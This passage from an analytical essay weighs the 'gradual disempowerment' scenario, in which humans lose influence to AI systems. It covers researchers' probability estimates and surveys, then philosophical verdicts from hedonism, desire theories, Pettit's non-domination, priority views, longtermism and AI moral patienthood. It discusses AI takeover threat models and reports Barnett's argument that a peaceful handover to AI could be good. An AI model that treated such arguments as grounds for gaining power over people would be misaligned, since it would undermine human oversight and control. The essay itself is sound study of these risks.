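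Jedlička's historical examples also support his opponents' case. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters had more success when they struck in 2023 for rules on AI. The studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. A revolt would therefore have its best chance early, while employers and armies still rely on people, but most people would then be growing richer and have the least reason to rebel.

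His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss as global and permanent, but if even a few states kept people in charge and stayed strong enough to defend themselves, the result would be something like Shulman's patchwork. Whether they could stay strong enough depends on how much efficiency they lost by keeping people in charge, which neither paper estimates.

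Jedlička does not predict that resistance would succeed. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. On his account, the comfortable period is less predictable than Mowshowitz or Duvenaud suggests and could end in recovery, repression or war.

### What the probabilities are worth

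Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He defines doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. The estimate covers every route to that result, so it is not the probability that a gradual loss of influence ends badly. The single future he finds most likely begins with gradual disempowerment, which a failure of alignment or a faster takeover then cuts short. His estimate also depends on his values. He said it would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition among other beings was good in itself.

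A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. Duvenaud's figure is about twice as high but is for a different event. Davidson's factor of ten is a ratio and applies only if engineers solve alignment. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, and they don't show who is more pessimistic.

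In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among six options: a takeover by one superintelligent system, the slow failure described in Christiano's essay, the violent failure described there, war, deliberate misuse, and "other". On average they rated the scenarios as about equally likely, which gives the slow failure very roughly one sixth of the probability. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening would then put the slow failure at about 3%.

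Researchers disagreed more sharply than the average suggests. Individuals often strongly favoured some scenarios over others, though they were unsure of their answers. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before ChatGPT and before Kulveit and colleagues separated disempowerment from badly chosen targets. No later survey seems to have divided the risk in the same way.

A much larger survey from 2023 shows how unreliable the answers can be. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people could not control AI, although the second event is a special case of the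 first and so cannot be more likely. Neither question distinguished a sudden loss of influence from a gradual one, or extinction from a future in which people are rich but have no influence.

Specialists on AI risk have thought about these scenarios for longer than most conference authors, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose that career. Many of them know each other and read the same essays, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. None of them has a record of forecasting the end of human labour, because it has never happened. Davidson spent a couple of days on his notes and called them very rough. Greenblatt had not read the paper in detail when he wrote his first objection, and he agreed with a complaint that it was all opinion and no argument. The specialists' reasons are more useful than their numerical estimates because readers can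 check whether the reasons hold.

Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in history and economics and would like better forecasting methods. He and some colleagues are trying to train a language model only on text written before 1930, have it predict the headlines of 1940, and compare its predictions with the actual headlines. They could then apply the technique that worked best to a current model to forecast the next decade. This would give such forecasts their first track record, but it would come from a century when every economy and army still needed people.

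## How the verdict changes with ethical views

People who agreed on a forecast of the next century could still disagree about whether to welcome it. In his New York Times column *Would You Press This Button?*, Ezra Klein (2026) sets forecasting aside and imagines a deal with known terms. If Americans press a big red button, China becomes so advanced that Americans can barely understand what is happening in its economy and science. In return, they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they can never take back the control they gave up. AI takes China's place in a more extreme version that Klein associates with technology's visionaries.

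People in the gradual-loss scenario don't get such a clear choice. Klein himself expects people to lose control in small steps through competition, and the wealth isn't guaranteed. The Americans he describes also know what they have given up, so they are more like the rich but frustrated family than the deceived one.

Klein thinks that human control is inseparable from human understanding. OpenAI's systems recently took an afternoon to solve two central problems in his father's field, the mathematics of how electrons move through disordered crystals, and this troubles him even if everyone benefits from the results. Fondacaro (2026) replied in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that most people already depend on things they don't understand and on decisions made by strangers. Society controls medical scanners through licensing, liability and regulation, and patients needn't know the physics. This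 answers Klein's point about understanding better than his point about control, because in the gradual-loss scenario AI systems also do most of the work of regulators and courts.

Fondacaro describes Klein's answer to the question as "a troubled maybe-not". Klein draws on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and he complains that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". Someone who values control only as a means to wealth and health should press the button, because Klein's terms promise more of both without control. Anyone who hesitates must value control, or something that depends on it, for another reason.

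### Pleasure and the experience machine

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Desire theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

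A hedonist would probably prefer the contented but deceived family's life to an ordinary life in 2026. The parents are healthy, comfortable and proud of their wetland, and their pride feels just as good even if the wetland does not exist. Whether a hedonist would also prefer the frustrated family's life depends on how much the family's suspicions spoil its days. Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives even years after winning, but unlike this family, they had no reason to suspect that most of what they asked for never happened.

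If the pleasure of the cheap virtual worlds and drugs that Kulveit and colleagues mention outweighed the misery of poor food and housing, hedonists would have to call even a life in poverty better than many lives today. Many people would take this as a reason to reject hedonism.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose their experiences in advance and, once inside, do not know that they are in the tank. Nozick thought we should refuse to plug in. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them. He also argued that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone in a tank is not really brave or kind.

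The deceived family's life is partly like life in Nozick's experience machine. The wetland and the reformed government they believe in are not real, but their marriage, children and house are. Someone who agrees with Nozick should therefore discount only part of the family's happiness. The size of the discount depends on how much public achievements contribute to a good life.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced, such as restoring the wetland. He was still uneasy, because what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". If he was right, even the best attainable future would lack something, because AI systems would do nearly all the work in it.

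Felipe De Brigard suspected people refuse Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. For *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along by mistake and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay. Half chose to stay even when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave in that last case.

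The deceived parents would face De Brigard's question of whether to leave, while a reader in 2026 faces Nozick's question of whether to enter. Attachment to the familiar would lead the parents to keep their life and the reader to reject it, so neither reaction is a reliable guide. Dan Weijers tried to reduce this bias in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) by asking people what a stranger should do. Fewer people chose reality than in Nozick's version.

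De Brigard's groups were small, and about half of the people who were told nothing about their real life still chose it over the familiar one. His results weaken Nozick's argument, but people still seem to give reality some weight. Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) describes a form of hedonism that could allow for this, because it counts pleasure as worth more when the thing that pleases us is true. On this view, the herons would be worth something to the parents, though less than the parents believe.

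### Getting what one wants

The rule of thumb is a simple desire theory, because it counts only what people would want if they were well informed. By this rule, the scenario is somewhat better than today's society. The frustrated and deceived families can have the same score, because a desire can go unfulfilled whether or not anyone finds out.

But it isn't obvious that the parents' own lives go worse because a wetland on another continent does not exist. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that might be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. It would be odd to say the recovery makes Parfit's life better.

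One solution is to count only desires about one's own life. The family then looks much better off, because AI-run firms can probably supply it with food, housing and medicine, and many of its unfulfilled desires concern other people and distant places. However, a mother who has given ten years and much of her money to a wetland may see it as one of her life's main projects. If so, the project's failure would make her own life go worse, even on this narrower theory.

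People can also adapt their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when those wants may have been shaped by what people can get. He also discussed the Industrial Revolution, which might have improved people's lives while raising their wants even faster. On a simple desire theory, that faster rise in wants would count against it.

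The gradual-loss scenario could produce the opposite result if the family's grandchildren never thought of restoring a wetland or reforming a government, and a simple desire theorist would have to call that a success.

Elster did not object to every such change. He distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's knowledge from the deliberate effort of a Stoic or a Buddhist to want less, and from manipulation by somebody else. If the grandchildren lost interest in politics because voting changed nothing, they would have adapted like the fox, but if a media company taught them to prefer its games, it would have manipulated them.

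Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, a brick kiln worker in southern India who carried heavy loads for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion. For a long time she did not complain, because she thought this was how things were. In another part of India, Nussbaum met malnourished women without reliable clean water who had apparently seen nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. If only satisfied wants mattered, the programme would have harmed them by making them want clean water before they had it.

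### Goods that people need not want

Nussbaum's alternative is a list of ten "central capabilities", things everyone should have a real chance to do or be. They include bodily health, play, close relationships and living with concern for nature. The tenth is control over one's environment, which covers holding property and taking an effective part in political decisions. Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a minimum level of each, and she does not think having a lot of one makes up for having too little of another.

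By this standard, the family does very well on health and play but falls below the minimum for political control, and no improvement in medicine can make up for that. A prosperous citizen of a working democracy in 2026 is therefore better off in one essential respect. But someone who now lacks clean water, medical care and political rights could gain the first two in the scenario and would have little political control to lose.

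Other lists allow trade-offs, so a philosopher who ranks long life and free time above achievement might favour the family, while one who gives achievement the most weight probably would not. The deceived family does worse than the frustrated one on any list that includes knowledge, because it is badly mistaken about what its money and votes have done.

These theories explain what is wrong with contentment produced by manipulation, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. A person who would gladly press Klein's button may not see why a philosopher's list should override their own judgement.

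### Living under a kind master

Even if losing control did not harm people's well-being, it might make them less free. In the Harvard lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball of OpenAI, speaking for himself, said that if the machines that ran the economy held humans "in high intrinsic regard", people might benefit enormously from the machines' work. He still wants humans to remain in charge.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would call people who depended on such machines unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another to the extent that

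1. it has the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still a slave, because the master could give one at any time.

Pettit does not object to delegation. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend may refuse to hand it over tonight, but the owner set that rule and can still change it. Likewise, people can leave many decisions to AI without becoming unfree as long as they can take those decisions back, which they can no longer do in the gradual-loss scenario.

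Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham think that only actual interference makes people unfree. Matthew Kramer, who defends a modern version of this view, imagines a gentle giant strong enough to rule his community but who prefers to live alone in a cave. The giant could dominate everyone in Pettit's sense, yet his neighbours seem perfectly free. Kramer and Ian Carter think Pettit's worry is really about the probability of interference, which is usually high for people under a powerful master.

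An example with invented numbers suggests how reliable a kind master would have to be. Suppose that a person makes ten important decisions a year and that the AI systems in charge block each one with a probability of 1%. The person has a 90% chance of getting through one year without a blocked decision, but only a 0.2% chance of getting through sixty years. If the probability of blocking each decision were 0.01% instead, the chance over sixty years would be 94%. Someone who cares only about interference could accept a master this dependable, but Pettit could not, because the master would still have the power to interfere.

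Pettit replies that people don't become free by pleasing whoever has power over them. Isaiah Berlin had pointed out that a prisoner doesn't become free by losing the desire to leave. Pettit thinks the same is true of a prisoner who charms the guard into unlocking the door. His argument is strongest where people have to watch their behaviour to keep a master's favour. It seems weaker for the family in the scenario, which may never need to please anyone.

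Pettit's theory is also difficult to apply to a gradual loss of control because he thinks that only agents, such as people, companies and states, can dominate others. The charity that sends false photographs may qualify, and so may a government that no longer needs its citizens. But much of the family's loss comes from competition among millions of systems, none of which is in charge. On Pettit's account, the family may therefore have lost its influence over society without anyone gaining the power to dominate them. Some readers of Karl Marx, including William Clare Roberts in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), think that a market can itself dominate people.

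### Employees and voters today

If Pettit is right, many people under present-day capitalism are already unfree. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that American employers have powers over their workers that we would call dictatorial if a government had them. Employers can dismiss most employees for almost any reason, including things said or done outside work. One of her examples is Apple, which made shop workers wait up to half an hour a day, unpaid, to have their bags searched.

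Resigning does little for a worker who has no savings and expects the next employer to behave the same way. Pettit has defended a basic income partly on these grounds, because people who can afford to leave a job do not have to please their boss. The family in the scenario has this security as long as its dividends last. It is free of a form of domination that many workers face every day, which counts in the scenario's favour.

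Citizens also have less influence than their legal rights suggest. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion surveys. Average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence after accounting for the views of rich people and organised interests. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, is less bleak. Rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and when they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

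Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that existing inequalities of wealth and political power will worsen AI's harms. On his view, people's weak influence today is a reason to worry more about AI, even though it leaves them with less to lose.

Today's employees and voters have ways to limit the power others hold over them. Workers can strike because employers need them, and voters can sometimes replace a government. A persecuted person may be able to move to another country. These protections are uneven, and a poor migrant may have almost none. But if people in the gradual-loss scenario have permanently lost all of them, most citizens of today's democracies are freer in Pettit's sense, even those with a bad boss.

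Fondacaro, who has worked in both law and psychology, thinks that people's sense of autonomy depends mostly on the institutions they deal with directly. They need a say that makes a difference at work, in health care and in their families. A family could have some say of this kind in a society it did not control as a whole, if its local school still changed its plans when parents objected. The deceived family would not count as having it, because Fondacaro rejects arrangements that make people feel heard while ignoring them.

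### The worst off

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit called this the priority view. On this view, the scenario could be a large improvement, because about a tenth of humanity now lives in extreme poverty and has very little influence to lose.

However, the worst off might get very little of the new wealth. If wages disappeared and people lived only on what they own, the poorer half's share of income would fall from 8.5% to 2%. The table shows what each half of humanity would then get, according to the rule of thumb.

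| | Today | Gradual disempowerment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 0.051 | 0.020 | −61% |
| Richer half | 0.549 | 0.980 | +79% |
| Everyone | 0.600 | 1.000 | +67% |

The total rises by two thirds, but the half of humanity with the greatest needs loses most of what it has. Anyone who gives strong priority to the worse off would consider this a change for the worse. So would someone who thinks doubling a poor person's income is exactly as good as doubling a rich person's, because on that view the change is as bad as everyone losing about 16% of their income.

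Fairly small transfers could reverse this verdict. If the richer half gave up a little over 3% of all the claims that people hold, the poorer half would be as well off as today. But the poor would need some way to obtain the transfer. Their labour and votes currently give them some bargaining power, so the people with the least influence may most need to keep what influence they have.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains. He allowed inequalities in wealth only if they benefited the worst off, and he argued that a reasonably prosperous society should not trade political liberty for more money. A rich country that pressed Klein's button would be making that trade. Rawls accepted that very poor societies might have to put economic development first, so his objection applies less clearly to them.

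### People alive now and people who may live later

Klein's deal is permanent, so the verdict also depends on how much the interests of future generations count. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". On such views, we should care about people who will exist whatever we do, but nothing is lost if other happy people are never born.

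Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who is born, because they change when and with whom people have children. A society that hands its economy to AI would soon have different children than it otherwise would have. If only people who will exist whether or not this happens count morally, then nearly everyone who counts is already alive or will be born soon.

These people would have good reason to accept a comfortable period that outlasted them. By the previous section's arithmetic, somebody with 60 years to live needs about 36 comfortable years to do as well as today. A fifty-year-old might have only 36 years left. That person would do badly if wages disappeared before dividends or transfers could replace them. But if medicine greatly extended life, people alive now would also have to live with the long-run results.

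Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so they count the people who might never be born. Longtermists, who need not be utilitarians, think that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things we can do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use several estimates of how many people might live in the future, the lowest being about 100 trillion. If permanent disempowerment made those lives just 1% less valuable, the loss would equal the value of a trillion lives. That is a hundred times the ten billion people who might enjoy the comfortable period.

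A longtermist can therefore agree that the family is better off than anyone today and still consider its situation a disaster, if the loss of influence is permanent and people had a good chance of something better. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate effects so far ahead, and even a small error in the 1% figure would affect the result more than everything that happens to people alive today.

### AI systems that may have interests of their own

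The comparison so far covers only people's gains and losses. But some AI systems may become moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Matthew Barnett has argued that if they do, a gradual and peaceful loss of human influence could be good overall. He sees no impartial reason to care less about a mind because it runs on silicon. If AI systems can flourish, a civilisation made up largely of them may contain more well-being than one that people control. He compares AI systems to children, whom most parents are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully.

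If AI systems hold the half of the economy that people do not, and hold it for their own benefit, their claims are worth 25 in the rule of thumb. If they turned those claims into well-being as effectively as people do today (0.6), they would add 15 to the human score of 1.0. The total of 16 is far above today's 0.6 but below the 30 of the best attainable future. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds might need far fewer resources than people for the same well-being. If the AI systems needed half as many as this estimate assumes, the total would be 31.

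The sum leaves out any AI systems in the best attainable future. If people kept control, they could still create happy digital minds or share resources with those that already existed. Barnett doubts that they would do much of this. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), he argued that people spend most of their money on themselves and those close to them, so AI that serves human wishes would not necessarily do the most good. The best attainable future is also less attractive under Pettit's theory if AI systems are moral patients, because they might be slaves even if their owners were kind.

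The argument fails if AI systems feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a future full of technological wonders but with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

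The answer also depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, an AI system can be well or badly off only if it has experiences. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI agents may already have beliefs and desires, and so might have well-being on a desire theory whether or not they are conscious. Barnett's case is easier to make on a desire theory, although many people would find it strange to let the interests of a being without feelings outweigh those of a hungry child.

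Conscious AI systems might also have bad lives. Companies train AI systems to be productive, and a system that suffered could still do excellent work. If there is a 20% chance that the systems are conscious, and their lives would certainly be good if they were, they add an expected 3 points to the score. If good lives and equally bad lives are equally likely, the expected gain is zero. People would be taking an irreversible risk before they knew whether anyone would benefit.

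Even happy AI systems might not do anything worthwhile with their power. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano rejected the comparison of AI systems to our children and thought it just as accurate to compare them to the corporations we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe while pursuing something like profit. He thought some AI systems could be good successors to humanity, but that people should find out which ones before handing over control.

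Ball's objection to handing over control is less impartial. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he calls his position "human chauvinism" and argues that people should stay in charge because they built civilisation. The article agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for not explaining what is valuable about human life or rule. Without such an explanation, human control would be hard to defend if AI systems turned out to be conscious and wise. But being a moral patient does not give anyone a right to rule. We owe a great deal to children and animals without letting them run the government, so people could treat AI systems well and still keep control.

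### Verdicts on the three versions

The table compares each version of the scenario with today's society, from the standpoint of a fairly comfortable person in a democracy unless the row concerns other people. In each version, people have lost their influence permanently. Total utilitarians compare whole futures, so in their rows "today" includes the prospects people have in 2026.

| View | Rich but frustrated | Contented but deceived | Poor |
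|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Probably better | Better | Worse, unless cheap pleasures make up for hardship |
| Satisfaction of informed desires | Slightly better at 4% effectiveness, worse below 2.4% | The same as for the frustrated family | Worse |
| Satisfaction of desires about one's own life | Better | Probably better, unless its failed projects were central to its life | Worse |
| Nussbaum's list | Worse in political control, which wealth cannot offset | Worse, for the same reason | Worse |
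| Lists that allow trade-offs | Depends on the weight of health and leisure against achievement | Less good than the frustrated life, because knowledge is missing too | Worse |
| Freedom as non-interference | About the same or better if interference is rare | About the same, if deception does not count as interference | Worse if others keep people from what they need |
| Freedom as non-domination | Worse for most citizens, though better in having no boss | Worse | Worse |
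| Priority to the worst off | Better only if the poor share in the wealth | Better only if the poor share in the wealth | Worse |
| Only people who will exist anyway | Better if the comfort lasts their lifetimes | Better if the comfort lasts and deception does little harm | Worse if it happens in their lifetimes |
| Total utilitarianism, if AI systems have no well-being | Worse, if people now have a fair chance of a much better future | Worse, on the same condition | Worse |
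| Total utilitarianism, if AI systems flourish | Possibly much better | Possibly much better | Possibly better in total, though terrible for people |
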